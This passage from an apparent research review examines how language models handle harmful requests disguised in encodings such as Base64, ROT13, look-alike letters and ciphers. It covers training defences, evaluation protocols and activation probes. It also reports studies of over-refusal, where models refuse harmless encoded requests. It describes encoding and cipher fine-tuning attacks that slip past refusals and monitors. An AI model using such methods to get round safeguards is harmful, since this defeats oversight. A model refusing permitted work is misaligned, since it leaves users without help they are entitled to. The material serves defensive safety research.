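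The arithmetic explains why this test is informative. If a model refuses a harmful Morse-code request with probability 0.3 each time, the chance of at least one refusal in eight independent attempts is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94.

If a model never refuses harmful requests in a given encoding, sampling more replies makes no difference. A developer could sample eight replies per request to find encodings where the model already refuses sometimes and training only has to make it refuse more reliably. As a deployed defence, though, this would require generating eight replies instead of one and using a judge to select the best. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* attributes the unreliable refusals to superficial shortcuts that models learn from training on direct refusals, and reports that training them to reason about safety helped.

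### Consistency training

The objectives above require someone to write the right reply to every request. Consistency training uses the model's own reply instead. The developer records the model's reply y₀ to a plain request x, then trains the model to give the same reply when the request is disguised. This trains the model to satisfy the equation for a general defence, V(f(x)) = V(x), with whole replies in place of verdicts.

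The simplest version has the unwieldy name of bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, because its inventors used it against biased reasoning. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out the loss for a group of related prompts. If the group consists of one request in k encodings, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log P_θ(y₀ | fᵢ(x)).

Suppose y₀ is a refusal, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 when the request is in ROT13 and 0.05 when the request is in Base64. The loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.05 ≈ 0.7 + 3.0 = 3.7, mostly from Base64. Apart from a factor of k, this loss is the average-loss objective with the model's own replies.

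In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed sets of replies go out of date because the developer's policy may change or the replies may come from an older, weaker model. With consistency training, the developer generates new replies from the current model before each training run.

The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and disguised each in several ways, such as adding role play, attaching text before or after it, or hiding it in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. None of the disguises they name is an encoding, so the results are evidence about the method but don't show whether it works against Base64 or ciphers.

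The table gives their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain disguised harmful requests, while XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildguardTest attacks that succeeded | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
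| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Replies from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| ACT, which matches activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped most attacks, including some of types not used in training, but the trained model refused a quarter of the WildJailbreak requests it would otherwise have answered. This is unsurprising, because every training example taught it to refuse. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would fix the problem, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation. The two harmless test sets contained only 86 and 105 requests, so their percentages are imprecise.

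Training on replies from an older model sometimes worked better than training on fresh ones. On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, 33.7 per cent of ClearHarm attacks still succeeded after BCT, which uses fresh replies, compared with 3.9 per cent after training on the older replies. On Gemini, training on the older replies stopped fewer attacks but caused less over-refusal.

Encodings seem well suited to this method because a short program can pair any number of plain requests with encoded versions that have exactly the same content. Harmless requests are as easy to include as harmful ones. If the model answers "How do I bake bread?" in English, the loss also rewards it for answering the same question in Base64, which works against refusing all encoded requests.

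But the encoding sometimes matters to the request. If a programmer pastes in a Base64 string and asks why its padding is wrong, a reply to the decoded text would be useless. The training data would need to distinguish encoded requests from questions about the encoding itself. The developer must also remove requests that the model handles badly in plaintext, because consistency training would teach it to give the same bad reply in every encoding. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse.

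The fourth method in the table, activation consistency training or ACT, makes the model's activations on the disguised request resemble those on the plain one. It minimises the average of

‖h_{t,l}(disguised) − h⁰_{t,l}(plain)‖²

over token positions t and layers l, where h is the activation in the model being trained and h⁰ the activation in the original model. The comparison needs matching tokens. Irpan and colleagues tried matching at every position, which made training go wrong, so they used only the tokens at the end that the two prompts have in common.

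When role play is placed before a request, the prompts with and without it may share the whole request. Plain text and its encoded version, such as "Hello" and "SGVsbG8=", have no such overlap, and often the only token the two prompts share would be the marker that ends every prompt. ACT could then train the model to process an encoded request like a plain one at only that position. That could be enough, because the activations there help determine the start of the reply, but it is a much weaker constraint than in the published tests.

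### Learning from the model's own replies

BCT trains the model on replies that it did not produce in response to the disguised prompt, so it may learn to reproduce their wording without correcting the mistakes it would make itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead train the model on its current replies in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*.

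They make two copies of the model, a student that they train and a teacher that stays fixed. The student receives the disguised request x̃ and writes a reply. The teacher receives the plain request x and calculates how probable it would have found each token of the student's reply. For token t, the difference is

δ_t = log P_student(y_t | earlier tokens, x̃) − log P_teacher(y_t | earlier tokens, x).

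Suppose the student begins a reply with "Sure", a token to which it assigns probability 0.8 and the teacher assigns 0.01. Then δ = ln(0.8/0.01) ≈ 4.4, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student instead begins with "Sorry", to which it assigns 0.1 and the teacher assigns 0.95, δ is about −2.3 and training makes "Sorry" more likely. The student then writes new replies, so the training data changes along with its behaviour.

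Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on another 100. The disguises were fluent rewrites, such as a request presented as part of a film script, not encodings. Before training, the rewrites succeeded against the three models 32, 38 and 36 per cent of the time. On-policy training reduced this to 0, 0 and 1 per cent, and BCT reduced it to 0, 4 and 0 per cent, so the two methods worked almost equally well.

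A harder test used an attacking model trained separately against each defended model. After BCT, the attacks succeeded on about 12 per cent of requests to Qwen3-4B and 4 per cent of requests to Qwen3-8B, compared with 0 and 1 per cent respectively after on-policy training. The size of on-policy training's advantage is uncertain because the paper reports BCT's results inconsistently. Its results section gives an average attack success rate of 5 per cent for BCT across the three models, while its abstract implies 13 per cent.

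After BCT, the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, fell below 10 per cent on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. On-policy training preserved much more of these abilities. However, Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for BCT, so each update changed the weights more, which may account for some of the damage.

On-policy training would be particularly useful for encodings because the teacher needs only the plaintext to score the student's reply, whether the message is in Base64, ROT13 or a stack of both. However, the student must be able to decode the message at least some of the time. If it replies to every Morse message with confused guesses, the teacher will assign them low probability, but the student may have no better reply to learn from. The method also takes more compute than BCT because the student must generate new replies throughout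 training.

### Decoding inside the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, where they can decode a request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to use those steps for safety.

1. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It then gave the model requests together with the relevant safety rules, and collected replies whose reasoning referred to the rules. A second model that knew the rules filtered out poor examples.
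3. It removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so the model had to learn the rules and how to apply them.
4. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the second model, again with access to the rules, scored the replies.

In OpenAI's main example, a user wrote in ROT13 to ask for help evading the police, and told the model, o1, not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message into English letter by letter. It identified the request as an attempt to get round the rules, compared it with OpenAI's policy and refused. The model can decode a harmless message in the same way and answer it, such as "Jung gvzr vf vg?", which becomes "What time is it?"

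Training a model to decode a request in its reasoning before deciding whether to refuse has a good chance of carrying over to new encodings, because the model can then apply the safety training it received in ordinary English to the plaintext. The pipeline in *Blind, Not Weak* also has the target model restate the request, but a separate guard judges it, whereas here the model judges the plaintext itself.

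OpenAI's announcement reports strong generalisation to unfamiliar situations but gives no figures for encoded prompts. In the accompanying technical paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues tested generalisation to encodings more directly by removing encoded prompts from the safety training data. The resulting model resisted encoded attacks about as well as one trained on all the data. This is the best evidence in this section that training can provide a general defence, because the test held out encodings as a whole category. However, the model would still have seen encodings in the internet text used in pretraining, so the result applies to encodings it already knew. A test on harmless encoded requests would also be needed to check that the model does not refuse encoded text in general. On ordinary English, at least, OpenAI found that o1 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless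 requests.

The method can still fail when the reasoning never states what the user wants. A model may follow a program that assembles a harmful request without writing that request out, as the small models in *Blind, Not Weak* often seemed to do. Decoding errors are also more likely in long ciphers. If a model decodes each letter correctly with probability 0.999, it will decode a 200-letter message without error about 82 per cent of the time. A few wrong letters rarely hide the topic, and an error bad enough to mislead the safety check will often spoil the answer too. Decoding the message at about four tokens per letter would add about 800 tokens to the reply, a noticeable delay for a user who pastes in a harmless string.

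*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that models trained this way can retain unsafe behaviour from the model they started as, so even decoding a request correctly in their reasoning does not guarantee that they will refuse it. The paper proposes a sampling method that lowers attack success when the model is in use but requires extra computation.

The form of the safety rules matters too. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that models trained to reason from example cases, instead of relying on long lists of detailed rules, resisted attacks better and over-refused less. For encoded requests, a rule that named particular ciphers would miss any it left out. A few worked cases, some harmful and some harmless, could show the model how to decode a message before judging it.

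Wang, Tang and colleagues point out in *More Thinking, Less Talking* that written reasoning may leak harmful information and show attackers how the model makes safety decisions. An operator can hide the reasoning from users, as o1 tried to do with the decoded message. Wang, Tang and colleagues instead aim to build the benefits of this reasoning into the model's weights, so that it needs no written safety reasoning. If a request arrived in ROT13, a model trained this way would have no plaintext to check unless it could decode the request in its activations.

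## Telling correct refusal from refusing everything encoded

A model trained against encoded requests may refuse 99 of 100 harmful requests in a given encoding because it recognises the harm, because it refuses everything in that encoding, or because it cannot read the text. A tester can tell these cases apart by sending harmless requests in the same encoding and checking whether the model can read them.

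| Explanation | Harmful encoded requests refused | Harmless encoded requests refused | Can the model read the encoding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises the harm | Most | Few | Yes |
| It refuses the format | Most | Most | Yes |
| It cannot read the text | Often most | About as many | No |

A model that cannot read a request may say that it can't help, and some judges also count an irrelevant reply as a refusal.

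Researchers rarely test models on harmless encoded text. For *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on disguised attacks and two on over-refusal. Only one of the thirteen, by Handa and colleagues, reported how often models wrongly treated harmless encoded text as unsafe. The rate reached 40 per cent for one model.

### Four models on matched requests

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and the 100 harmless ones that come with them. The two sets match by topic, so a model cannot separate them by subject alone. Each request appeared in three forms:

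- plaintext, such as "How do I bake bread?"
- the same plaintext below a line announcing that the request is encoded
- the same announcement above an encoded version, such as "Ноw dо I bаkе brеаd?", in which Cyrillic letters replace some of the Latin ones.

GPT-5 mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. In plaintext, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 82 points. With look-alike letters, it refused 99% of both, a gap of zero.

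| Model | Plaintext: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Look-alike letters: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 82 | 99% / 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 81 | 91% / 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 79 | 93% / 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 37 | 91% / 63% | 28 |

When requests were written with look-alike letters, Llama refused harmful and harmless ones equally often, while Qwen still answered most of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would rank Llama slightly above Qwen.

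The four models were also hard to tell apart on harmful requests once the requests were encoded. Their refusal rates differed by up to 57 percentage points in plaintext but only 8 with look-alike letters. In simulations, four identical models typically differed by 4 points by chance, so the remaining differences are probably real but too small for a useful ranking. On harmless requests in look-alike letters, the models' refusal rates differed by up to 69 points.

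Mistral's results show how misleading it can be to test only harmful requests. With look-alike letters, its refusal rate rose from 38 to 91 per cent on harmful requests, which would normally count as a large gain in safety, but it also rose from 1 to 63 per cent on harmless ones. Its harm gap fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

The judge counted replies as refusals not only when the model declined, but also when they were irrelevant or merely repeated the encoded text. Two other language models checked a sample and put 63 and 49 per cent of the judged refusals in those last two categories. With look-alike letters, 11 of Llama's replies to harmful requests and 26 of its replies to harmless ones repeated the text. Leaving these out changed Llama's harm gap by 0.2 points, so the repeated replies do not explain why the gap disappeared. But the 99 per cent figure for harmless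 requests is best read as the share of those requests that got no help, for whatever reason.

### The effect of announcing an encoding

Unlike a plaintext prompt, an encoded test prompt has altered characters and a line announcing them. The template-only condition keeps that line but leaves the request in plain English, which isolates the line's effect. Zhang and colleagues measured all three conditions in a separate run, so the figures differ slightly from those above. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless requests refused, then the harm gap in points.

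| Model | Plaintext | Announcement only | Announcement and look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 / 83 | 83 / 16 | 99 / −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11 / 82 | 12 / 80 | 33 / 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16 / 80 | 46 / 52 | 50 / 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 / 36 | 12 / 48 | 64 / 27 |

Llama refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in ordinary English when a line above them falsely labelled them as encoded. This announcement accounted for 67 of the 84 points by which Llama's harm gap shrank. Qwen hardly reacted to the announcement, and nearly all of the fall in its gap came from the encoded letters. On Mistral, the announcement widened the gap by raising refusals of harmful requests from 37 to 60 per cent, but the encoded letters then narrowed it by 21 points.

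These differences affect the choice of remedy. Converting look-alike letters back to Latin ones before the model reads them should help Qwen, but Llama would still refuse most harmless requests that included the announcement.

The experiment did not test a fourth condition, look-alike letters without the announcement. Someone who pastes in text containing stray Cyrillic letters does not announce them, and may not know they are there. The results therefore do not show how often these models would refuse that person.

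Zhang and colleagues used the same control in their study of guards and found that the announcement had little effect on Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard. The control still changed how they interpreted one result. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests written with combining marks, but it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless plaintext requests below the same announcement, so the 25 blocks are poor evidence that it recognised harm.

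### Checking that the model can read the text

Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to decode the requests and restate them. All four could read look-alike letters, decoding 88 to 98 per cent of the harmful requests. None could read Base64 or invisible tag characters, so the study has no meaningful harm gap for either. For three more encodings, the gap was unreliable on most of the models because too many replies merely repeated the text.

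The only other usable encoding was mathematical bold, a set of Unicode letters in which "Hello" becomes "𝐇𝐞𝐥𝐥𝐨". Its results differed sharply from those for look-alike letters.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 41% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 9% | 77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 44% | 6% | 38 |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | Undefined |

Mistral could not read mathematical bold at all, so its 100 per cent refusal rate, which would look perfect in a test with only harmful requests, was not based on their content. The other three models read the letters easily, so poor reading cannot explain why their results changed. The size of the loss evidently depends on the combination of model and encoding. The wording of the announcement may also matter, since it named a different encoding each time and Llama was very sensitive to the wording. A template-only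 test for mathematical bold would help to settle whether it does.

Tülu's results show why a tester should report both refusal rates as well as the gap. In the same run, its gap was similar for mathematical bold (38 points) and look-alike letters (42 points), but it refused only 44 per cent of the harmful requests in bold, compared with 93 per cent in look-alike letters.

Attack success rates can also mislead when models can't read the encoded requests. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sorted replies into harmful help, safe responses, misunderstandings and unclear cases. Five small open models gave harmful help with 22.9 per cent of plaintext requests but only 0.1 per cent of the same requests in Base64. Most of this drop came from the models misunderstanding the requests, as they did with 65.6 per cent of those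 in Base64. Of the 343 cases where a model gave harmful help in plaintext, 299 led to misunderstandings in Base64 and 34 to safe responses. Mistral 7B, for example, misunderstood one hacking request and replied with a recipe for tomato sauce.

Safe responses are hard to tell from misunderstandings. On the harder encodings, a human checker agreed with the automatic label on only 15 of 25 replies chosen from these two categories. Maddula also counted every short refusal as safe, whether or not the model had understood the request, and included no harmless requests.

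Asking a model to restate a harmful request is an imperfect test of reading, because the model may refuse even when it has read the request correctly. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, avoided this problem with a multiple-choice test. The model receives a request in an unusual spelling and four possible meanings. It cannot refuse, because it writes nothing and the tester only reads the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D. Each question appears four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, because small models tend to favour certain letters. In a control, one option is an exact copy of the text, and Bin Safi kept only results from models that picked the copy more than 90 per cent of the time.

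Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning for 78.5 per cent of harmful requests in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits, whereas guessing would give 25 per cent. Yet it refused only 5 per cent of Arabizi requests, compared with 94 per cent in Arabic script, and nearly all of its other replies were off topic or unusable. A model can therefore recover a request's meaning when asked for it and still miss it when simply answering. Asking models to decode the request first increased refusals in 11 of 15 combinations of model and spelling. Passing a readability check shows that a model can read an encoding, but the tester must examine its replies to find out whether it did so when answering.

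### What ordinary safety training changed

Zhang and colleagues tested the three versions of Tülu 3 that its developers released from successive stages of training. The first stage uses example replies, the second uses pairs of better and worse replies, and the third uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Measure | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
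| Plaintext: harmful / harmless refused | 100% / 45% | 96% / 17% | 96% / 16% |
| Plaintext harm gap | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Look-alike letters: harmful / harmless refused | 99% / 79% | 90% / 61% | 94% / 48% |
| Look-alike harm gap | 20 | 29 | 46 |
| Difference between the two gaps | 35 | 50 | 34 |

Between the first and third stages of training, the harm gap rose by 25 points in plaintext and 26 points with look-alike letters, so the difference between the two kinds of text hardly changed. The training recipe includes harmless examples chosen to reduce over-refusal, and most of the improvement came from the model answering more harmless requests.

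Training did not narrow the distance between the two gaps if one is subtracted from the other. As a share of the plaintext gap, however, the look-alike gap rose from 36 per cent (20/55) to 58 per cent (46/80), so by that measure the model caught up somewhat. At the end of training, a user who wrote in look-alike letters was still three times as likely to have a harmless request refused. These results come from a single training recipe and may not hold for others.

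The training cut refusals of harmless requests from 79 to 48 per cent, but a test using only harmful requests would have missed this improvement. Refusals of harmful requests in look-alike letters fell from 99 to 94 per cent, with five requests changing in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06, so a tester would have recorded no clear change or a slight loss of safety. Such a test can also make a model that refuses too much look better. Tuning Llama 3 8B on one encoding improved its refusals of harmful requests but made it reject almost all harmless ones.

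### Models asked only to decrypt

A model can also refuse wrongly because it misjudges the task. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models from 2024 to decrypt texts without acting on them. They argue that decrypting a harmful question is not itself harmful, because the output is only the question. A moderator investigating a reported message, for example, might need it decrypted.

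Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 99 per cent of harmless texts encoded with a Caesar cipher, but only 64 per cent of harmful requests. GPT-4o recovered 90 per cent of the harmless texts and 76 per cent of the harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues interpret such differences as over-refusal.

Some of the difference was due to small decoding errors. With Atbash, Claude decoded 90 per cent of harmless texts exactly but only 58 per cent of harmful requests, while the average similarity between its output and the correct text fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. With the Caesar cipher, similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.70, which is more consistent with outright refusals. The harmless texts also included news headlines, quotations and literature, some of which may be easier to decode than requests. Matching the harmful and harmless texts by topic would have made the comparison fairer.

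The models also decrypted the openings of harmful answers. Refusing makes more sense for these than for requests, since a complete answer could contain dangerous instructions. Averaged over four ciphers, Claude's exact matches fell by 20 points on harmful answers and 25 points on harmful requests, whereas Maskey and colleagues would prefer the larger drop to be on answers. Their view also conflicts with a simple use of the harm gap, which would count every refusal of a harmful encoded request as correct. A tester therefore has to specify whether the user wants the text decoded or the request answered.

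Maskey and colleagues also placed a perplexity filter in front of GPT-4o. Exact decryption of Caesar text fell from 90 to 10 per cent for harmless texts and from 76 to 6 per cent for harmful requests, while Morse code was almost unaffected. The filter was in effect refusing Caesar text and accepting Morse code, regardless of their content.

### The case for refusing a whole format

Refusing everything in a format can be a reasonable policy if few legitimate users send it. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a day containing Base64, and 100 are harmful. Refusing them all would turn away 99 harmless messages for every harmful one. If another format appears in only 200 messages a day and 150 are harmful, refusing them all would turn away one harmless message for every three harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether such a policy is reasonable for look-alike letters.

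Models should not refuse everything in Base64, because programmers use it so often. An operator could instead let the model decode and explain Base64 but not follow instructions inside it. This would still inconvenience someone who had encoded an ordinary question, but such users are probably much rarer than programmers with encoded data. If the model cannot read Base64, it should say so, since that helps a harmless user more than an unrelated answer, such as a recipe.

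Unusual spellings and scripts are also poor grounds for refusal. Bin Safi points out that Arabic and Hindi speakers routinely write in Latin letters online, so a rule against it would shut out ordinary users. Mixing Latin and Cyrillic letters within a word is more suspicious, but Maddula notes that text copied between websites can pick up look-alike letters. A guard can convert the look-alikes and check the text instead of refusing it. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) explains that Unicode includes special letter styles partly for mathematics, so a ban on mathematical bold would affect some scientific writing.

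Some invisible characters are part of ordinary writing, such as the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian needs to keep certain letters within a word from joining. In a multilingual test set, *The Right Byte First* (2026) found that 0.24 per cent of the boundaries between characters were next to a zero-width joiner or non-joiner, mainly in Sinhala, Kannada, Malayalam, Odia and Telugu. Each usually touches two boundaries, so roughly one character in 800 was one of these characters. A filter that refused every message containing them would block much normal writing in these languages.

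A narrower rule could refuse patterns that ordinary writing does not produce, such as an invisible character after every letter of an English sentence. This rule is easiest to justify for long runs of tag characters, provided it exempts the flag emoji that use them.

Even a well-chosen ban on an encoding protects only against the format it names. Llama refused 99 per cent of the harmful requests in look-alike letters but only 59 per cent of the same requests in mathematical bold. Blanket refusal is therefore a tailored defence. An operator who chooses it deliberately can at least explain the rule and invite the user to resend the message in plain text.

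### A test protocol

The following procedure can be used for any defence. For a guard, the tester counts blocked requests instead of refusals.

1. **Hold out encodings.** Hold out at least one whole family, and write new requests for the test. Zhang and colleagues chose their thresholds and encodings using the same 200 requests that they reported on, and they list this as a limitation.
2. **Pair the requests.** Match each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length, on the same topic and with the same task. In JailbreakBench, the harmful requests average 86 characters and the harmless ones 74.
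3. **Separate the encoding from its announcement.** Send every pair in plaintext, in plaintext with the announcement, and encoded both with and without the announcement.
4. **Check readability.** Test whether the model can read the harmful and the harmless versions, by multiple choice if its probabilities are available and by restatement if not. A guard that can only return verdicts cannot restate a text, so the tester can use the general-purpose model behind it as a rough substitute. Include an encoding that the model cannot read, to confirm that the check can detect failure. Report unreadable encodings separately, without a harm gap.
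5. **Sort the replies.** Distinguish refusals from answers, misunderstandings and repeated or garbled text. Try the judge on harmless plaintext first. One judge that Zhang and colleagues tried labelled 61 to 70 per cent of replies to harmless plaintext requests as successful attacks, so they reported no attack success rates.
6. **Report both halves.** Give the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests for each encoding, along with the harm gap and the ensemble attack success rate over all the encodings.

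With n requests in each half, the 95 per cent margin of error on the harm gap is approximately

1.96 × √[(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / n],

where r₁ and r₂ are the two refusal rates. For Qwen with look-alike letters, the rates were 0.91 and 0.30 and n was 100, which gives a harm gap of 61 points plus or minus 11. Halving that margin would take 400 requests in each half. Repeated runs add some variation of their own, which moved the harm gap by 1 to 6 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

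## Detecting harmful content in a model's internal activations

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, needs no decoder of its own because it can use whatever decoding the model does to answer. It might also cover new encodings without extra work as the model learns to read them, because they would affect the same activations.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes the activations at one layer and one token and returns a probability of harm:

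p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w · h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The constant b is added to this sum, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For example, with three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, so p = σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

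To train the probe, a developer runs prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the harmful prompts and low for the others. The model doesn't change. Many probes use the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only those at the last token can reflect the whole prompt. After training, the operator picks a threshold for p above which the system blocks a request, and perhaps a lower one above which it sends the request for review.

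Probes take little extra compute to run because the model computes the activations anyway. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a probe on one layer has 4,097 numbers to learn. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) used a larger probe that reads every layer and has about 262,000 weights. The paper also fine-tuned the same model as a guard, which added roughly 90 million weights. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined features from several layers into a guard called SIREN, which outperformed leading open guards with 250 times fewer trainable weights. The paper did not test SIREN on encoded requests.

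### Why one probe might cover many encodings

A probe could detect encoded harmful requests if a model that understands them represents their meaning much as it does in plaintext. If encoding a request changes the activations from h to h + d, the total inside σ changes by w · d. The activations can change a lot without much effect on the probe's output, as long as w · d stays close to zero. If it does for every encoding the model can read, the probe satisfies the equation for a general defence, V(f(x)) = V(x).

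If an encoding adds the same amount to every request's score, the probe may misclassify requests even though their ranking is unchanged. Say a harmless request scores −2 in plaintext, a harmful one scores 2, and the probe flags anything above 0. If the encoding adds 3 to each score, they become 1 and 5, so the probe flags both requests.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) give some evidence for shared representations. They found that a model's middle layers represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. The pattern also held for arithmetic, code, images and sound. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text or code, its activations were often closest to those for English words with a matching meaning.

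In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in the ROT13 cipher. They then applied the logit lens, which uses the model's final step for choosing a token to decode an earlier layer. Partway through a ROT13 word, the lens often produced the English word the model was encoding. This worked best around layer 58 of 80 and much less well at layer 40.

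Fang and Marks caution that their training method may have favoured this result, because the model learned from ROT13 translations of its own English reasoning. ROT13 also maps very simply onto English. They studied what a model writes, whereas a defender needs to know how a model represents a request it reads.

### Ciphers that a model learned through fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer could use this to teach the model a cipher in which it no longer refuses harmful requests, with training data that looks harmless to a filter. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) built CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness), a benchmark for this problem. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on seven ciphers, and other copies for ordinary purposes such as chat and protein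 research.

They trained one probe on last-token activations at layer 32 from many fine-tuned copies, including four of the cipher copies, and held out the other three ciphers. They compared it with a 2024 Claude Sonnet model as a separate monitor, and with self-inspection, in which the fine-tuned model judged the input itself. The table gives the share of harmful encoded requests that each method caught.

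| Cipher | Used to train the probe? | Probe | Separate monitor | Self-inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| First words of lines of verse | Yes | 100% | 45.8% | 87.4% |
| Substitution alphabet 50 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Substitution alphabet 51 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Substitution alphabet 52 | No, but similar to 50 and 51 | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
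| Last words of lines of verse | No, but similar to first words | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |
| Keyed letter grid | No, held out as a new family | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

The paper's headline figure of over 99 per cent matches the probe's average over the seven ciphers (99.4 per cent), but not its result on alphabet 52. Both other methods did better than the probe on alphabet 52 and slightly better on the letter grid. The probe's advantage came entirely from the two verse ciphers.

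This is probably because both alternatives were instructed to reject encrypted messages. A substitution alphabet turns English into obvious gibberish, which a monitor can reject without decoding. Lines of verse look ordinary, and the separate monitor had never learned to decode the words hidden in them. OpenAI's moderation service, a standard content filter, had no such instructions and caught at most 0.2 per cent of the requests in any cipher.

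Self-inspection uses a model that knows the cipher, but the customer fine-tuned that model and could train it to approve harmful text. A probe is harder to influence but may not be immune, because it depends on activations that the customer's training has changed. Youstra and colleagues did not test attackers who train against the probe.

CIFR cannot be used to measure the probe's false-positive rate on any cipher, because it contains no harmless encoded requests. On the copies fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, the probe classified 99.6 to 100 per cent of prompts correctly, but these test sets contained only plaintext prompts, both harmless and harmful. If half the prompts were harmless, an overall error rate of 0.4 per cent could mean a false-positive rate of up to 0.8 per cent.

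The lack of harmless encoded text also makes it unclear what the probe learned. According to the published algorithm, the harmful training examples came from the cipher copies and the harmless ones from the other copies, so the probe could have separated the two groups by recognising that the model was processing a cipher. It must have learned more than that, since it also classified nearly all the harmful plaintext correctly, but a probe that flagged harmful plaintext and everything in cipher would get the same scores.

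Youstra and colleagues also found that a probe trained only on plaintext did poorly on unseen ciphers, and that adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it dramatically. They conclude that the probe came to recognise harm independently of the cipher, but the result would also fit a probe that had learned from the added family that encoded text is always harmful. Testing it on a few harmless questions in the held-out alphabet, such as how to bake bread, would have helped to show which explanation is right.

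The letter grid is also a weaker test of a new family than it seems, because it works much like the character codes in the training data. The grid replaces each letter with a fixed pair of digits, and the character codes replace each letter with a fixed number, so a model that learns either one learns a one-to-one table from letters to numbers.

Youstra and colleagues then removed their probe's direction, w, from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 directions each separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, and later ones did better than chance until about the 300th. They infer that harm occupies many dimensions, so a single probe could miss some of it. But the two sets of prompts came from different sources and different copies of a model, so they probably differ in many ways besides harm, which would also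 produce a long series of successful probes.

### Scores before and after a model learns a cipher

He and colleagues avoided the main problem with CIFR's training data by training their probes on the original Llama 3.1 8B, without any of the test ciphers. They trained the probes to detect requests related to biological weapons. The researchers encoded the users' messages in five ciphers and measured how well the probes worked. They then fine-tuned the model to read each cipher, using ordinary conversations and lessons in encoding and decoding, and ran the same probes again without retraining them.

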